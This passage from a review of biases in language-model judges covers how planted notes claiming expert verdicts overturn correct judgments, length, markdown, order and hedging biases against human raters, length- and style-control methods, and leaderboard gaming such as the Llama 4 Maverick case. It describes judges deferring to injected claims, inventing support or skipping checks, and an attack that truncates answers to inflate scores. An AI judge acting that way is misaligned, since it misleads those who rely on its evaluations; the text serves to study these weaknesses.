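The judge that is most accurate without a note is the least accurate with a hostile note. Opus's rate varies little between the five sets, from 36 to 48%, while Qwen's ranges from 12% on software repairs to 77% on databases (36 of 47 verdicts). Another possible explanation for Sonnet's low rate is that it favored work in its own style, since Sonnet 4.6 also produced the work under review in two of the sets, including the largest.

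These rates include changes that would have happened by chance. A majority of three can change even without a note, and because the rate covers only verdicts that were right, every such change counts as harm. Chance matters little for a rate of 38%, but it matters more for a weaker note in which someone admits to having only skimmed the work and thinks it might be incomplete. That note overturned 11% of right verdicts on average across judges and tasks, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

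In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, Sonnet counted the new rows, checked several of them and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed. Sonnet openly named the cue, unlike the judges in the label studies.

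Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. A panel of three models, one of which was Opus, attributed 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's to it. The smaller judges more often invented support for the note or stopped checking too soon. In one such case, an agent had analysed 12 made-up employees instead of the roughly 300,000 in the real database. Without a note, the judge compared the two and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When given a note that the work was complete, the judge never queried the real tables and scored it 95.

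A note's effect depends on its wording and stated source. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error a failed attempt contained, and the researchers measured what share of the remaining types a note led it to add. The share was 80% when the note credited the claim to a domain expert, 62% when the claim was unattributed, 54% when it was credited to an automated checker and 38% when it was credited to an earlier language model judge. Replacing "definitely" with "possibly" in the automated checker's note reduced the share from 62% to 22%. Asking the judge to check for the errors, without claiming that they were present, led it to add only 22–24%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the assertion itself, and attributing it to an expert adds to the effect.

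In four of the five sets, notes claiming failure overturned correct verdicts more often than notes claiming success did. On the file tasks, for instance, the rates were 50% for failure notes and 18% for success notes. Software repairs were the exception, at 21% and 36%.

More checking did not reliably help. On runs with more steps, the two Claude judges flipped more often and the two open models flipped less often. This is only a correlation. Harder tasks take more steps, and a note that contradicts clear evidence may prompt extra checks before the judge flips.

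Deferring to an expert can still be a good policy. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, a real expert is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right in about 86% of cases. A judge that is unsure of its own assessment should therefore follow the expert, but one that has just counted all 200 rows should not. All four judges made some distinction of this kind, giving up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones. Brown and colleagues also examined why the corrected verdicts changed. In 33% of cases the note led the judge to make a decisive check it had skipped, in 38% the judge weighed the same evidence differently, and in 29% it adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right.

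## People and judges given the same answers

Rewriting an answer or planting a cue can show what changes a judge's verdict, but not whether it would also change a reader's. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs. The longer answers may be better. If they are not, the judge may have learned a human preference, since developers train language models partly on human votes, or it may have a preference that people do not share. To find out which, a researcher has to ask people to judge the same 100 pairs.

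A fair comparison gives people and the judge the same texts, question and options, including a tie. It also has several people judge each pair, because people disagree and a judge cannot match two readers who choose differently. Most of the studies below fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

### Length

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first tested GPT-4 without human judgments for comparison. They had the open model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 generally preferred the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers note that this alone doesn't show bias, because Vicuna's longer answers may have been better.

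They then turned to HH-RLHF, a public collection of human votes on pairs of conversations with an assistant. The human raters also tended to choose the longer conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed with them often when they had chosen the longer one and much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers' bias score is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

V = P(judge disagrees | rater chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | rater chose the longer).

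GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Saito and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than people do, but the score alone does not establish this. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs. If a judge chooses the shorter answer in 12 of those 60 pairs and the longer answer in 12 of the other 40, it also chooses the longer answer 60 times, but V = 12/40 − 12/60 = 0.10.

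How much of GPT-4's score could arise this way depends on how often the raters chose the longer conversation. If they chose it 60% of the time, GPT-4 would have to disagree with them on 79% of pairs to score 0.328 without favouring length more than they do, which is implausible. At 70%, disagreement on 34% of pairs would be enough. Counting how often GPT-4 and the raters each chose the longer conversation would settle the question. GPT-4's score may also be lower partly because it agrees with raters more often in general, rather than because it favours length less.

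Pairs that people called a tie give a cleaner test of length bias. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied models that compare spoken answers. They converted conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, into speech, then selected the ties in which one answer was at least five tokens (words or pieces of words) longer. Every audio judge chose the longer answer significantly more often. GPT-4o-Audio still ranked the answering models almost as people did, with a correlation above 0.9, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the extra length did not favour particular models. The comparison is imperfect because the voters judged the original text while the judges heard speech, and one visitor's tie does not prove that two answers are equally good.

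Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers' quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. The 2026 judges that penalise padding may therefore treat length more like human readers do than GPT-3.5 did, but the rerun that found the penalty included no human ratings for comparison.

### Markdown

Soumik compared people and judges on 30 pairs of answers, each pair giving the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Two annotators chose the version they would rather read and use. Each saw the pairs in a different random order, with the markdown version randomly first or second. The last column of the table is computed from his figures.

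| Reader | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Tie | Markdown's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 63% | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Annotator B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 23% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | 97% |

The annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Soumik reports a rate 17 points higher for Llama, the smallest gap among the four judges that favour markdown. Llama declared many ties, though, and the annotators declared none. With ties excluded, Llama chose markdown in 22 of 23 pairs, 39 points above the annotators, and GPT-4o chose it at the same rate as they did.

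The human data in this comparison are weak. Soumik, who designed the test, was one of the two annotators. He excluded a third, who had picked the first answer in all 30 pairs. The remaining two agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected if each had chosen independently at the same overall rates. Soumik estimates a margin of error of about 13 points for the human average, so the true figure could be as high as 70%. Even 70% is well below the figures for both Gemini models, and below Llama's once ties are left out, but 30 pairs are too few to establish the exact size of the gap.

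A judge can exaggerate a human preference and still match human votes better than a judge that reproduces it. Suppose readers have a 57% chance of choosing the markdown answer in every pair. A judge that always picks markdown agrees with a reader 57% of the time, while a judge that picks markdown at random in 57% of pairs agrees only 51% of the time (0.57² + 0.43²). A developer who selects judges by their agreement with votes would therefore choose the one that exaggerates. If two models on a leaderboard are equally good and only one uses markdown, a 57% win rate gives it a lead of about 50 Elo points, while a 97% win rate gives it about 600.

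### Order

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) showed in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* that people are also sensitive to the order of the options. They paid online workers to pick the best of two or eight answers to questions from a forum for learners of English. In one condition, the workers saw the answers in random order. In the other, they also saw a made-up count of how many people had chosen each answer, with the most popular answer at the top.

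The position people favour depends on the set-up, as it does for judges. With eight answers, workers favoured those near the top, with or without scores. With two answers, they favoured the second when no scores were shown, but chose the first 58% of the time when scores were shown. That lean of 0.08 is about the same as GPT-5.4's on MT-Bench, though the tasks are very different and the first answer always had the higher score.

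The researchers found a similar effect in real votes. In August 2009, the programming forum Stack Overflow switched from listing answers with equal scores oldest first to listing them in random order. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to win a vote when it was listed first than when the order was random, and this advantage grew with the number of answers on the page.

These results show that a judge's preference can be a bias even if people share it. People favour answers because of their place in a list, but a judge should not.

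### Assertive and hedged answers

A confident tone can make human raters miss factual errors. Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words or to use technical ones. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 outputs, a second group scored their quality, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers themselves also checked a sample of 300 outputs for each type of error.

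The table shows the share of outputs with each of two errors, according to the crowdworkers and to the researchers. An output is inconsistent if it misrepresents information in the request, for example by changing a figure from the article it summarises.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
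|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers marked factual errors in about eleven times as many assertive outputs as crowdworkers did, but in less than twice as many cautious ones. Crowdworkers also found more errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious outputs contain fewer errors because they are shorter and make fewer claims.

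The researchers' own figures come from small samples. The percentages are consistent with factual errors in 6 of 48 cautious outputs, 12 of 59 written without an instruction and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so it is unclear whether assertive outputs contain more errors than ordinary ones. The evidence that crowdworkers missed the errors is much clearer. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay rates imply that they spent less than three minutes looking for seven types of error in each pair of outputs.

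Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and complexity (0.53), and the cautious outputs received the lowest scores. These correlations do not show that assertiveness or complexity caused the higher scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, on 900 outputs, refusing to answer lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller effects.

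*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests language model judges, which Hosking and colleagues did not do. Its benchmark, EMBER, consists of answers containing epistemic markers, which are phrases that express how sure the writer is, such as "I am certain that" or "I'm not sure, but". The judges either score a single answer or compare two. All of them, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for such phrases, and they penalised expressions of uncertainty most.

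People and judges therefore both seem to mark down hedging, but the two studies can't show which does so more. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole outputs, which also changed their length and content, while EMBER concerns particular phrases. The judges in EMBER also marked down expressions of certainty, whereas the crowdworkers gave higher scores to an assertive tone. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show how the judges of 2026 treat hedged answers. Brown and colleagues tested a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they varied the confidence of the wording in a note to the judge, not in the work under review.

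Penalising every hedge is a mistake if answers are meant to be reliable. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Suppose two models are each right on 60 of 100 questions. The first gives 90% confidence for every answer and scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The second gives 60% and scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The second model's confidence matches its accuracy, but a judge that penalises hedging would prefer the first. A judge that can check the answers should reward confidence in right answers and hedging in wrong ones.

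### Three yardsticks

Whether a judge's preference counts as a bias depends on what the judge is supposed to match. The target could be the votes raters cast, the choices they would make after checking the answers, or the truth.

Suppose a user asks how many moons Mars has. A short answer is "Two, Phobos and Deimos." A longer one adds that Phobos circles the planet in under eight hours, that Deimos takes about 30, and that Galileo discovered both in 1610. The last claim is false, because Asaph Hall discovered them in 1877. Raters in a hurry may well choose the longer answer, and some would switch after looking up the date. A judge that prefers longer answers would then match the hurried raters' votes but choose the answer with the error.

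The table extends the example to 100 invented pairs. The longer answer is the accurate one in 50 pairs, and the shorter answer in the other 50. Raters vote for the longer answer in 45 of the pairs where it is accurate and in 25 of the pairs where it is not. After checking, they vote for it in 47 of the first group and 8 of the second.

| Judge | Agrees with votes | Agrees with choices after checking | Agrees with the truth |
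|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 70% | 55% | 50% |
| Always picks the accurate answer | 70% | 89% | 100% |

Raters' votes can't be used to tell a judge that verifies every claim from one that counts words. The judge that counts words agrees with raters 20 percentage points more often than a coin toss would, which looks like skill. But it picks the correct answer no more often than a coin toss would, and all 50 of its errors favour the longer answer.

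**Votes.** Saito and colleagues argue that a judge that replaces human raters in training only has to reach the same conclusions as they do, whether or not longer answers really are more helpful. This is practical because large collections of human votes already exist and, by the researchers' estimate, a GPT-4 verdict cost about $0.05, compared with $0.75 for a human one. For a poem or a travel blog post, it is also hard to say what else a judge should match. But a judge that copies votes also copies the raters' mistakes, including their trust in confidently stated errors. Votes are also inconsistent. When Manakul and colleagues asked two new annotators to repeat six audio tasks, the new labels matched the existing ones only 69.5–83.0% of the time. A judge that agrees with votes 75% of the time may therefore have little room to improve.

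**Choices after checking.** This standard uses the choices people make after checking the answers for errors. Readers may like an answer less once they know it contains an error, but checking need not change other preferences, such as a liking for clear layout. Hosking and colleagues found that checking changes opinions. Crowdworkers who first looked for errors gave quality scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not. Those who had checked rated MPT 30B above Falcon 40B (3.77 to 3.66 out of 5), while those who had not rated Falcon slightly higher (3.79 to 3.76).

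It is difficult to say how much checking is enough. The crowdworkers who missed most factual errors had been asked to look for them. Giving raters a list of errors also influences what they care about, so a changed score may reflect that influence as much as better judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a more thorough procedure, in which raters label each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, using online research, an AI fact-checking assistant or both. The assistant makes checking easier, but if it makes the same mistakes as the judge, raters may approve the errors they were meant to catch.

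**Truth.** Matching the truth matters most where people cannot easily check an answer, and a judge that only imitates them adds little there. How much judges seem to have improved also depends on whether they are compared with the truth or with human preferences. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, newer judges matched correctness labels far better than older ones but were hardly any better at matching human preferences. However, correctness labels cannot show which of two correct answers is clearer, and many requests have no correct answer. Somebody must also establish the truth, and Hosking and colleagues admit that even their own careful ratings are not strictly unbiased.

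Saito and colleagues, who defend the use of votes, argue that a judge should consider length, unlike gender or race, because an answer can be too short or too long to be useful. They therefore require a judge to be equally accurate whether the raters chose the longer answer or the shorter one, rather than to pick longer and shorter answers equally often. This standard is reasonable if the raters' choices are sound, but it carries over any errors in them.

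The dispute therefore depends on whether people would stand by a preference once they knew its cause. Few would defend choosing an answer because it came first, or believing a false date because the writer sounded sure of it. But many would stand by choosing a numbered recipe over a paragraph, and a judge that does the same in moderation serves them well. Length is a mixed case, because a reader may value the extra detail about the orbits of Phobos and Deimos but not the invented discovery by Galileo.

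## Length and style in live preference data

Leaderboards hold thousands of comparisons between answers whose length and formatting vary by themselves, together with a judge's verdict or a person's vote. Nobody has padded or reformatted anything, so these data show which features go with winning on ordinary requests. They do not show whether an answer would still have won if it had been shorter. Researchers estimate that with a regression, which adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

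log-odds that X beats Y = strength of X − strength of Y + φ × (difference in length).

Once φ is fitted, setting the difference in length to zero gives a controlled win rate. Suppose X wins 60% of its comparisons, which is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in log-odds. If length contributes 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.105 corresponds to a controlled win rate of 52.6%. About three quarters of X's lead in log-odds is then associated with its longer answers. Whether X deserved that part of the lead depends on what the extra words contain.

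### Length control on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the tested answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data also favoured longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model developers could raise their scores by lengthening answers in ways that would probably not have worked on human readers.

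Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression with three terms:

log-odds that model m beats baseline b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

- θ is a model's general strength.
- d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over all instructions. The tanh function flattens out, so the first extra stretch of text counts most. With φ = 0.4, an answer one standard deviation longer gains 0.30 and an answer two standard deviations longer gains 0.39.
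- γ_x is how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly a model's results depend on that difficulty.

Setting d to zero removes the middle term. The length-controlled win rate is the average, over the 805 instructions, of the probabilities computed from the remaining terms. The baseline still scores 50% against itself, as it should.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling each model to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. A good measure of a model should not change much with such an instruction. The table shows win rates in percent.

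| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

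The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral and well for GPT-4 Turbo, but only partly for the others. Claude 2.1's gap between concise and verbose answers shrinks from 1.16 to 0.67 in log-odds. With the verbose instruction, its controlled score still matches GPT-4's score under the standard instruction. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

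The correction also brought the leaderboard closer to human votes. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07. Arena voters also like longer answers, but the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gives length more weight than they do. Models that wrote less than the baseline gained the most. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places, while several open models that wrote more than the baseline fell eight places.

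Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler corrections. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Length balancing averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones.

| Measure | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, standard and verbose | Points gained by cutting off bad answers |
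|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column describes an attack in which the researchers cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but because the model lost whenever its answer was short and won whenever the lengths matched, a plain regression predicted a controlled win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

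### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to its visitors' votes in *Does style matter?* (August 2024). The analysis adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then put on a common scale. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (a ratio of 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

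| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

An answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the votes, a lead of roughly 43 Elo points. Having one standard deviation more lists adds less than one percentage point. But when the regression omits length, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. The coefficient for any one feature therefore depends on which others the researcher includes.

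The next table shows how the overall ranking of some models changed.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

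The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell furthest in this selection, and both Claude models rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it moved only from fourth to third. Models with similar scores share a rank, and five of them started in sixth place, so a small drop in score can move a model down several places.

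The site later became LMArena and then Arena. In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the tone of each model's replies from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to "roast" them. Controlling for emoji and tone moved Grok-3 down and Claude 3.7 up on the leaderboard.

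These votes favour friendly replies. Judges in the experiments penalised even a cheerful tone, but those experiments used mathematics and science answers. Friendly replies may also win for reasons other than their tone. A refusal, for example, is more likely to sound neutral or dismissive than enthusiastic, and it loses because it doesn't help.

As of October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* covers separate rankings for text, images, web development and agents. Arena still publishes a style-controlled text ranking, though not always promptly. In the Hugging Face post *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reported that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in the top ten on Arena's website but missing from the published data. A maintainer then updated the data by hand. Other leaderboards have also adopted style control, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical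 Report* (2025).

### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released an open model, Llama 4 Maverick, and advertised a high score on the Arena. The score came from a different model than the one people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena called the model it had tested "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

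Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and the name on the leaderboard contained the word "Experimental". But the leaderboard did not indicate that the result did not apply to the downloadable model.

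LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), they show that the experimental Llama 4 model wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. That model ranked second on the Arena and fifth with style control. The standard version, which LMArena added a few days later, ranked 32nd.

Style control moved the experimental version by three places, while the two versions were thirty places apart. If Meta's customisation changed only the style of the answers, the four features capture little of that change. They leave out emoticons and tone, which Arena's later controls include, and the experimental version fell under those controls. The customisation may also have improved the answers in ways that voters were right to reward. In either case, the number of places exaggerates the difference,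 because the scores of neighbouring models often differ only marginally, as The Decoder notes.

Style control also doesn't correct for how developers choose the version they submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release, and that some developers could withdraw scores they did not like. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants inflates the score by about two standard errors on average, or about 20 points if each score has a standard error of 10 points.

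Private tests and large amounts of vote data also help a developer learn what Arena voters like. When Singh and colleagues raised the Arena share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

### Citation counts and votes

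*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how citations relate to people's votes, whereas the experiments with planted citations tested judges. The study used a version of Chatbot Arena whose models search the web. Between March and May 2025 it collected about 24,000 conversations with 13 models, along with 12,652 votes.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer, all requests | 0.334 |
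| Length of the answer, factual look-ups only | 0.156 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant |

Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often. The preference for length was less than half as strong when users wanted a single fact, so a length correction based on the average over all requests would overcorrect factual answers and undercorrect others. With the number of citations held constant, references to technical sites, blogs and social media were associated with slightly more votes, and references to Wikipedia with slightly fewer. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for news.

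The similar coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations are the most worrying result. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between the two and may be swayed by the presence of a reference alone. That is plausible, since checking a source takes much longer than voting. But the evidence comes from only about 800 conversations, in which a language model split the answers into claims and decided whether each cited page supported its claim. If the model labelled some supporting citations as irrelevant, the two coefficients would move closer together even if users did check. Irrelevant citations may also be more common in broader answers, and users may be voting for the breadth.

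Comparing search settings comes closer to holding the model constant. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons with a wider search and 57.6% with a medium one. The wider search produces more citations, but it also gives the model more information, so the higher win rate doesn't show that citations alone win votes. GPT-4o's win rate did not differ significantly between the two settings.

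Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and they do not treat the votes as correct answers. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time.

### When length carries information

The main objection to length control is that a longer answer may win because it contains more. Suppose a judge ignores length and counts only correct points, each worth 0.2 in log-odds. Model X makes two more points than the baseline on average, and every point takes the same number of words. X then wins about 60% of the time. But because the difference in length is always proportional to the difference in points, the regression attributes X's whole advantage to length and gives a controlled win rate of 50%. The correction has removed a real difference in quality, even though the judge had no length bias.

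Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges prefer longer answers largely because they contain more information. They divide the quality of an answer into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information, which they estimate with a measure of entropy. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions with several variants. The judge preferred the original answer to the same answer pasted three times, which was longer but added no information. It also preferred the originals to concise answers and to answers full of broad, unrelated details. But it preferred answers that GPT-4 wrote after an instruction to be comprehensive over the originals. This judge did not reward length alone, though the comprehensive answers may have differed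 from the originals in more than the amount of information.

Hu and colleagues propose matching the lengths of answers rather than subtracting the effect of length afterwards. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compares each tested answer with the reference in the same range. To check the method, they asked 25 people from the technology industry to judge the same pairs. The table shows the win rates, in percent, of three kinds of GPT-4 answer. The "enhanced" answers come from a prompt that asks for detail, relevance and logic.

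| Answers | People, usual reference | Judge, usual reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because the length-controlled rates differ by 7 to 24 points from those of people who saw the usual reference. This comparison is wrong because those people were choosing between answers of different lengths, while length control estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. The people who saw matched references are a better comparison, and the gaps there are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

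A weaker form of the objection still holds. For answers by Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, the length-controlled rate is within 4 points of the matched human rate on detailed answers, but 18 and 22 points too high on concise ones. Length control seems to raise the rates of very short answers too much, which is the same weakness that the attack with cut-off answers exploited.

Hu and colleagues also ran the five sets of reference answers through AlpacaEval as if each came from a separate model. GPT-4 wrote all of them, so a perfect correction should give the five sets similar scores, unless the word limits made some answers worse.

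| Average length in words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Up to about 700 words, length control reduces a 50-point spread in win rate to about 10 points. Beyond that length, the raw win rate falls a little and the length-controlled win rate drops sharply. The baseline's answers average 364 words, so the regression has almost no data comparing a 913-word answer with one of similar length and has to extrapolate.

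Matching avoids this extrapolation, but a reference that GPT-4 has lengthened or shortened to fit a word range may be worse than one of natural length, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Matching also stops the evaluation from measuring a skill that users care about, knowing how long an answer should be. A model that writes 900 words about a yes-or-no question is compared with a reference of similar length.

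Both methods can show how much of a reported improvement is associated with length. Training the open TÜLU 2 models with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made their answers about 40% longer. The largest model's win rate rose from 7.3% to 15.7% against the usual reference answers, and from 10.9% to 17.9% against references of matched length. In log-odds, matching length removed about a third of that model's gain and nearly half of the two smaller models' gains. The remaining gain is better evidence that the training improved the answers.

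### Why the votes cannot settle the cause

Including each model's strength in the regression accounts for models that are generally both better and wordier than others, but not for differences between one model's own answers. A model may write more on the questions it knows most about, and then win because of what it knows. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more likely to be right. More votes wouldn't remove this problem, because they would contain the same link between length and quality.

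*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) uses a better measure of length, counting only the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", "Canberra" is sufficient, and "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 29 characters too many. A regression that used this excess would penalise fewer useful words. But the method needs a short answer that everyone accepts as complete, which a request for a travel plan doesn't have, so the paper's 304 prompts cover only unclear messages, simple facts and one-line coding tasks.

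LMSYS planned to run randomised trials on the effects of length and markdown. For example, the site could randomly show visitors either a model's original answer or a condensed version with the same facts. Any difference in votes would then come from the condensing. Such a trial would be controlled, like the experiments on padding, but would use the varied requests of real users.

Without such a trial, a coefficient from past votes poorly predicts what happens when a developer deliberately makes answers longer. The length of most answers voters saw was related to their content, and padding breaks that connection. The coefficients also depend on who judged the answers. AlpacaEval's φ reflects the preferences of GPT-4 Turbo, which favoured longer answers. For a judge that penalises padding, as those of 2026 do, φ could be negative, and the same correction would then raise the scores of wordy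 models.

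## Where the biases come from

Changing a prompt shows what affects a judge's verdict, but not what inside the model causes the effect. Researchers can investigate the cause by altering the model's internal computation and checking whether the bias changes, or by comparing models that differ in one respect, such as their training. Without either kind of evidence, an explanation is conjecture. Most of the evidence concerns small open models because outsiders cannot alter the internals of commercial ones.

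### Attention and the order of the answers

A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's representation with information from other tokens. In nearly all current models, attention runs from left to right, so a token cannot draw on the tokens after it.

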